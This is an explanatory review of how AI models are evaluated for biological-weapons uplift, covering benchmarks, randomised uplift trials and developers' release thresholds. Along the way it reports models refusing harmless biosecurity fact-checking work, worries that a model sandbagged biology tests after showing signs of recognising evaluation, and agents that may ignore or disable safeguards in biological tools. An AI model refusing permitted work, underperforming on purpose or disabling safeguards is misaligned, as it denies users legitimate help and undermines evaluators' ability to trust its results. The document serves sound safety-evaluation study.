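A developer can avoid most of this by giving evaluators a helpful-only version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on OpenAI's June 2026 flagship, reports that the version intended for launch refused outright on an agent task about biosecurity screening, while the helpful-only version set a new record.

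Which version of a model to test depends on the deployment decision. According to Ackerman and colleagues, how to handle refusals depends on whether an assessment concerns the basic model or the version people will use. The basic model is more relevant for an open-weight release, because users can remove the refusals. If a company offers the model through its own service, both versions matter.

Models also refuse harmless work, which is another reason not to treat a refusal as evidence that a model lacks ability. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that he tried to have AI agents fact-check his review of research on biosecurity evaluations, and nearly every model he used ended up refusing because of the subject. SecureBio uses a separate test, BioTIER, to measure whether models refuse the right questions.

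### When models beat every expert

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, and SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54%. The newest published result, from December 2, 2026, is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio put at about 61%. That is level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly three points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead.

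A benchmark is saturated when better models no longer get meaningfully better results. Scores on the virology test can still rise by 39 points, but its comparison with virologists is saturated. GPT-5.5 had already beaten every virologist tested, so a model that knew far more would get the same 100th percentile. The other question sets reached that point with earlier OpenAI models.

The remaining 39 points may not all be usable either. In its first round of testing, SecureBio noticed that models sometimes consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. If the key is wrong on some questions, a model that answers them correctly loses marks. Nobody has published an estimate of how many questions have wrong keyed answers.

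Donoughe describes this as a general problem in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his farewell as head of SecureBio's AI group. Experts write the questions and other experts check the answers, so once models outperform the best scientists, nobody can supply the right answers for a harder test. He adds that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree, and how hard it is to put what they know into words.

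Saturation matters for release decisions because a saturated test can't provide rule-out evidence. Leading models no longer get the low scores that would suggest they can't give expert-level advice. A high score still shows that a model has the knowledge, but it is now expected of a new flagship model and does little to help a developer decide whether this release is more dangerous than the last. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of its scores partly so that people can see when a test is saturated.

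Small differences between recent models are also hard to interpret, because a slightly lower score could mean that the model knows less, that the test is noisy or that the model deliberately did worse, which is called sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the virology and pathogen tests but scored lower than its predecessor on molecular biology and World Class Biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted a slight drop on some of OpenAI's own biology tests as well, although OpenAI still places the model at its "High" level for biological and chemical capability. He worried about sandbagging because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, but he offered no evidence that it had sandbagged here.

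Test settings also affect scores. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Biology when SecureBio tested it before release, but SecureBio's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies a GPT-5.5 score of about 59%. The later score may come from the released version or from a different setup. The gap is larger than many of the differences between one model and the next.

### What could replace the expert answer key

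Donoughe proposes tasks that are too hard for people to do but that they can check. Biology has many such tasks, because a model can predict the result of an experiment and researchers can then run the experiment to see whether the prediction was right.

OpenAI has begun to do this. According to the system card that Turner quotes, it asked GPT-6.2 to estimate the probability that each experiment behind the 21 unpublished results mentioned earlier would support a given hypothesis. The model can't have memorised results that nobody has shared, but with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses would noticeably change the score. In another new test, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and is graded separately on accuracy and novelty.

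OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 6, 2026) introduced 100 tasks built on raw laboratory data. OpenAI explained that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

Models still have room to improve on these tests, but the tests are so new that nobody knows which score should cause concern. OpenAI says in the same system card that the simulated laboratory exercise has no indicative threshold for worrying uplift. Saturated tests have a clear human comparison but can no longer distinguish between models. The new tests can, but without a known danger threshold they are not yet much better as a condition for release.

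Donoughe also concedes that checking predictions doesn't work for new ideas, whose value may take years to become clear. Experts can at least try to judge a model's new ideas by questioning it. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without refusals, using minimal, open-ended prompts like those someone without specialist knowledge might use at an early stage. Turner reports their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The same model scores nearly three times the expert baseline on virology troubleshooting, so knowing the field's agreed answers and combining ideas in new ways seem to be largely separate abilities.

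This is one of the few recent published findings that point towards a missing ability in a leading model, but it is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Two people took part and deliberately kept their prompts simple, so a skilled and persistent questioner might have got more out of the model. The details are secret for good reason, but outsiders therefore can't judge how hard the two tried.

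### Agents combined with biological tools

Most of these tests examine a general-purpose model by itself or with a few tools that the evaluators chose. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief dated July 31, discusses agents that use specialised biological AI, such as programs that design proteins. The Forum warns that the combination may have abilities that don't show up when evaluators test either part alone.

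It describes two ways this could happen. First, many biological tools are hard to use, and an agent could choose the right one, prepare its inputs and interpret its output for someone who couldn't. This would matter even if the agent didn't advance biology. Second, an agent could help skilled people go further by coordinating several tools over many rounds of design.

The Forum therefore wants evaluators to test agents and tools together, including whether agents can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. SecureBio has run a similar test, asking models to reproduce published biological AI tools. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards recovered between 78% and 107%, depending on the task. Restricting access to a tool gives less protection than it appears to if a capable agent can rebuild it from a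 description. The Forum also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools won't be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

The evidence for the central claim is thinner. The brief is preliminary and draws largely on experts' opinions and other people's studies. SecureBio's ABLE tasks test the combination directly. GPT-5.6 Sol refused some of them, including the broadest planning steps, but got the best results of any model on the rest. This shows that models can operate such tools competently. To show that the combination adds something new, evaluators would have to compare an agent with tools against the same agent without them, and against a skilled person using the tools without an agent.

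Even so, a test of a model alone is best read as a minimum estimate of what a user could do with it. Someone may publish a better design tool after launch, changing what a user can do with the two together even though the model stays the same and no new release triggers a test. The Forum says developers should keep reassessing these risks. A release condition based on a single round of testing before launch would miss this change unless it also required developers to retest when important new tools appear.

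## Controlled trials of what people can do with a model's help

A randomised controlled trial is the most direct way to measure biological uplift, as opposed to a model's own ability. Researchers recruit participants, usually novices, and randomly assign each to a group that may use AI models or to a comparison group limited to ordinary tools, such as search engines, videos and online textbooks. Both groups attempt the same tasks with the same materials and deadlines. Assessors then check the results against a standard the researchers fixed in advance, ideally without knowing which group each result came from.

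Random assignment makes the people with a model and the people without one similar on average in skill and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would likely produce, the model probably caused the difference. The comparison group shows how much novices can do without AI. If researchers studied only people who had a model, they could see that a novice finished a task, but not whether that novice would have finished it anyway with help from YouTube.

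*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as people do with its help, they may only be passing on its answers. If it does better alone, they are failing to get the best results it can produce.

### Why "fivefold uplift" needs a baseline

Researchers can report the gap between the groups as a difference or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. Because a ratio has no units, it allows comparisons between studies that measured different things, but it also hides the baseline:

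| Success without a model | Success with a model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 4 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 20 points | 200 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 80 points | 800 |

Uplift is fivefold in all three rows, but the number of people who still fail with the model's help ranges from 995 in every 1,000 in the top row to none in the bottom row. How much the uplift in the top row matters depends on how many people attempt the task.

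The ratio is undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because the calculation divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, chance could produce this flag. If 2% of novices can do a task without AI, a comparison group of 30 will contain no successes more than half the time, and a single success in the group with AI would then count as infinite uplift.

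A fivefold gain in skill also doesn't mean a fivefold gain in danger. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when they imagined a trial with the results in the middle row of the table. The respondents seem to think laboratory skill is an important obstacle but far from the only one.

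What researchers count as performance also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using models for harmful tasks, eight about weapons and one about cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. Earlier studies of planning and research tasks by RAND and OpenAI found ratios of 0.94 and 1.15, neither distinguishable from no effect. These ratios compare scores for written work, and a plan can score 2.5 times as high and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. Four of the nine evaluations gave no sample size, and only OpenAI's had public data.

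### Novices at a computer

The clearest evidence of large uplift comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The study used eight sets of questions and tasks, including tests of virology and pathogen work from SecureBio, where several of the co-authors work.

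Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months. Each alternated between working with and without models, so they served as their own comparison group, though the rotation was fixed rather than random. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. The researchers assigned them at random, and most did one task in one condition. Participants in the model condition could combine several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

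Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than percentages. A 5% chance of success means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is an 18% chance. The two ratios are fairly close here because the baseline is low. If the baseline were 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times the baseline.

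On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. On the pathogen test, novices improved from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts still scored higher in molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The virology result is striking because the novices included people with degrees in English or film, but the comparison favors them because they had up to an hour and a half for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

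The models usually scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The best model scored 49.2% in molecular biology, nearly twice as much as the novices with models. Most participants tried to verify the models' output, but they weren't good at judging the result. When participants with models said they were completely confident, they scored about 45% on average.

Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from models helping people find the right source. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

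Ten people produced nearly all the results on written questions, so the study provides little evidence about how much novices differ from each other. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which makes them less typical of the public but perhaps more like a determined attacker who has practised.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that safeguards did little, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because participants who didn't mention a safeguard may never have triggered one.

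### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory trials are much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1.

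Each group had five people, so one person's result changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Three people with o1 and one without it finished on the first attempt, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the counts were four and three, a ratio of 1.3. A final chemical analysis found the intended product for three people in the o1 group and two in the other, a ratio of 1.5.

Romero-Severson and colleagues gave no confidence interval and said the study was too small for statistically significant results. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment alone would have produced a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably helped the internet-only group more, since more people in it failed the first time.

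The pilot was more useful for showing what problems arise when people work with models. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but some people lost time reading its long answers.

In the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public laboratory trial, which most later arguments are about. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models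 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (77 people). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

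Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all the core tasks. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

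The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons. They also split the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people in the model group than in the internet group had reached each of 21 steps.

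Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. It seems fair to conclude from the trial that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little.

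### What a null result can exclude

A null result means researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, not that they showed it is zero. If 6.6% of novices can complete the core tasks without AI, the interval for the main outcome is consistent with a success rate with AI from under 2% to about 17%.

The trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift, at least for these tasks and models and for novices given eight weeks. An effect that large would have meant a success rate of 33%, or about 25 of the 77 people with models, but only four succeeded.

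A doubling is much harder to rule out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the real rates were far lower. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If two more people with models had succeeded, the model group would have done better than the group without them.

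Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should treat missing a danger as worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they give fivefold uplift as an example. When a trial finds no effect, they want an equivalence test, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect would be worrying and then test whether the real effect is smaller. The Active Site trial was large enough to detect a fivefold effect, but that threshold seems high. If 7% of novices can already do something dangerous, a doubling to 14% is surely worth knowing about.

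The average may also be the wrong measure. About 18% of the internet-only group succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If success at the two tasks were independent, only about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% did. A few capable people probably accounted for most of the successes at the hard tasks. Someone who seriously attempted biological misuse might be more like these capable participants than like the average one, and the trial had too few people like that to show how much models helped them.

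In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of working through one project from start to finish.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

The two large studies used many of the same models at about the same time. One found that people became more than three times as accurate with a model's help, and the other found no clear effect on completing the work.

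Part of the gap exists because the studies measured different things. A participant in the computer study could answer one question correctly and move on, while a laboratory participant had to get a long series of decisions and physical steps right. But that doesn't explain where the laboratory participants went wrong.

One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, know-how that people get from practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, models that give better written advice may not help novices much more.

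The cell culture results don't fit this explanation well. Experts had expected novices to struggle because people usually learn the technique from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded.

Novices may also have been unable to get good advice out of the models. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most benchmarks, using technical terms that a beginner wouldn't know. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. In the model group, 40% of people never uploaded an image, though models can help interpret images. However, the people who used models most did no better at cell culture than the others, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

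A third explanation is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) reanalyses the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models from the cloning task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work. That choice needs no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help with it.

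In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who had both the right materials and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% from the original figures.

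Nobody can know how many of the others would have succeeded with a workable plan, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate. This is still the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it is based on what people actually did. However, it covers only one task, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

The explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written prompts. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Their finding is indirect evidence, since it shows that the models' advice has improved but not that novices can now do more with it.

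Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. They and their SecureBio colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, which is a reason to take the argument seriously. But it is still expert opinion, and experts predicted the results of the Active Site trial badly. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was that 27% of people with models would finish the core tasks, against 12% of those without. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% with models and 30% without.

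After learning the results, the forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% in the model group if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis came out. If they had known how many people failed because of bad advice, they might have expected faster change.

### Fitting a trial into a release

A trial can affect a deployment decision only if its results arrive in time. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, whereas SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report. METR (2026), one of whose staff helped lead Active Site's trial, reports that four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year and that four new leading models came out while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after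 the last session. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR sees a shortage of people who can run such trials as the main obstacle, and money is less of a problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Researchers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but METR notes that models now outscore the experts on most of them within months, which shortens the benchmarks' useful life.

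Both large studies gave participants several models, whereas a release decision concerns one. This was realistic, because an attacker could use several too. But if uplift had been high, nobody could have told which developer's model caused it. Testing one model at a time would need more participants or more trials.

Ethics limits how realistic the tasks can be. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that their products could not be combined into something dangerous. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work.

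Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more systematic way to infer uplift on dangerous tasks from results on safe ones. Researchers would score tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. The idea is sensible but far from ready. In the main text, a safe task must account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which accounts for only about 6%. Nobody can ethically test whether uplift on safe tasks predicts uplift on a dangerous one.

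Task difficulty creates another problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, since an easy task leaves no room for uplift. But when almost nobody finishes with AI either, as in the Active Site trial, researchers need many more participants to detect a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on describing where people get stuck rather than aim for statistical significance. They say that regulators don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer. Deciding whether a model meets a release condition does require one, so their approach would improve the science but wouldn't settle whether to release the model.

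The case for making uplift trials standard is that developers' thresholds depend on how much a model helps someone, and no other test measures that directly. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that even red-team exercises usually end once a model produces something harmful, without testing what the same person could have done with a search engine. They want developers to publish results for people alone, the model alone and the two together. They also want government institutes to register trial plans securely and keep the results in one place.

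They accept that developers can't run a full trial for every release. Between trials, they would use a statistical formula to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores and call for a human trial only if the prediction passed a set level. Building the formula would require many comparable trials, which don't yet exist. It would also have to account for why similar models produced large uplift in tasks done at a computer and little in laboratory work.

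METR proposes a regular series of trials instead, perhaps two a year, with benchmarks for each release in between. If a trial found serious uplift, developers would tighten the safeguards on models already in use. They would have to build those safeguards beforehand, since good ones take months to develop. The public would meanwhile face a higher risk for a few months, which METR considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight releases. Developers would have to finish a trial of an open-weight model before releasing it for the trial to protect anyone.

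## How a test result becomes a release decision

Developers describe their capability thresholds in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's score, along with the other evidence, means that it has reached one. If it has, the developer applies the response it promised for that threshold. Two companies could get the same score and still decide differently, because they worded their thresholds differently or because one requires proof that a model is safe before releasing it, while the other releases it unless there is proof of danger.

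### What three companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. The table compares it with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
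|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known weapons | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Enabling experts to develop highly dangerous novel threats, or completing the whole process without people | None |
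| Evidence | Expert judgement, with no preset score | Automated tests with preset indicative scores, then closer study | Early-warning tests with alert levels set below the threshold |
| Response | Maintain the protections introduced in 2025; at the higher threshold, extend them to more uses | Adequate safeguards before release; at the higher threshold, during development too | A safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release |
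| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | An internal governance body |

Anthropic's system cards call its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons with potential consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars but would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

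Neither of Anthropic's planned responses includes withholding the model, but the company says it would strongly consider a pause if it saw a need for one.

Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

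Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering a required review, though the Trust can ask for one.

Anthropic has issued five versions of this policy in 2026. The February version was a complete rewrite that separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, partly because of its competitors. The rewrite also introduced a public list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these goals are explicitly not hard commitments.

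The biological thresholds changed too. The older wording, preserved in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered all CBRN weapons and did not mention how much damage they could do. The current thresholds leave out radiological and nuclear weapons and apply only to weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's threshold definitions had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. More detail should make a decision easier to check, but if a developer rewrites a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has clarified the threshold or raised it.

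### Claude Opus 4

The best-known release decision involving biological risk came in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to deploy a model with ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections against misuse and theft of the model, and check that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards.

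Opus 4 didn't clearly belong in either category. Anthropic had run ten biological evaluations, by Epoch AI's count, including the trial in which people with the model scored 2.5 times as high as people without it on plans to acquire a biological weapon. That was half the fivefold increase that Anthropic had said would indicate "significant additional risk." Epoch AI pointed out that the group without the model had scored 25%, so a fivefold increase would be 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%. Anthropic hadn't published the scale.

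Anthropic considered whether it could show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. This trial did not prove that the model was dangerous, but the company concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", so it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step. Anthropic later explained that better results on its evaluations meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

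Releasing Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards let Anthropic go ahead without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. If it hadn't, the safeguards were merely unnecessary. Anthropic would have needed confidence that the model was below the threshold only if it had released the model with ordinary safeguards. It still had to rule out that Opus 4 needed safeguards stronger than ASL-3.

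The reasoning also assumes that the safeguards are running. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), until April 2026 they were not running for one large group of users, the contractors who rated and tested models.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

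### How Anthropic classified later models

By 2026 Anthropic had become more confident that its models were past the lower threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1, and that Anthropic considered the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the rewritten policy. *Section 2* of the summary describes a shift from deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold to judging the overall level of risk.

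In its later system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says it treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but judges that it doesn't cross CB-2. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. According to a news item carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty about novel ones.

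*Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agreed that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2 but had reservations about how Anthropic had established this. Most of the case depended on experts finding that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

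The critique also questioned an automated test in which models and people attempted the same computational design task. People had two to three hours. The model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units in which models process text. That many tokens would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. A model that fails on a small budget might succeed on a larger one, so failing this test is rather weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Anthropic could check by showing how the score changes as the budget grows.

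The CB-2 verdict had limited practical effect. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only the lower one. A finding of CB-2 would have added a stricter recommended standard, under which even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. That standard is one of the industry recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone.

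### Two errors and the burden of proof

A developer can mistakenly hold back or restrict a safe model, or release a dangerous one. Better tests reduce both mistakes, but with a given set of tests, a developer that guards more against one will make the other more often.

Too much caution harms ordinary users, most visibly biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology-related blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many had stopped harmless work. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

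The opposite mistake, releasing a dangerous model, is harder to observe because the model may do no harm for years. In September, however, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The report is a reason to take misuse by trained people seriously, but it doesn't show how much the models helped them.

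When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof determines which mistake a developer risks making. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 20%. A rule that requires safeguards unless the developer is 95% sure the model is below the threshold would require them here, because the developer is only 80% sure. A rule that requires safeguards only if someone is 95% sure the model is above the threshold would let the developer release it without them. With a 95% standard, the burden of proof decides the outcome whenever the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is between 5% and 95%. The biological evidence on leading models has probably put them in that range for most of the past two years.

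How sure a developer should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and *C* the cost of restricting a safe one. If the restriction works, it is the better choice on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm is 99 times the cost of restricting the model, restricting it makes sense once the probability of danger passes 1%. If the restriction has a much higher cost, so that the harm is only four times as large, the threshold rises to 20%. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure *H* for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Still, the formula shows why weak evidence can be enough to justify adding filters but not keeping a useful model off the market.

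In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Because the change put the burden of proof on the developer, doubt about Opus 4 led to stronger safeguards. The change also left outsiders without a fixed score for checking the company's decision.

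The 2026 policy still favours "a strong argument" from the developer, but under the industry recommendations that argument should now show that people won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. A highly capable model can meet this standard if its safeguards and security are good enough. The standard is closer to what the public cares about, but the argument now depends on more than biological tests.

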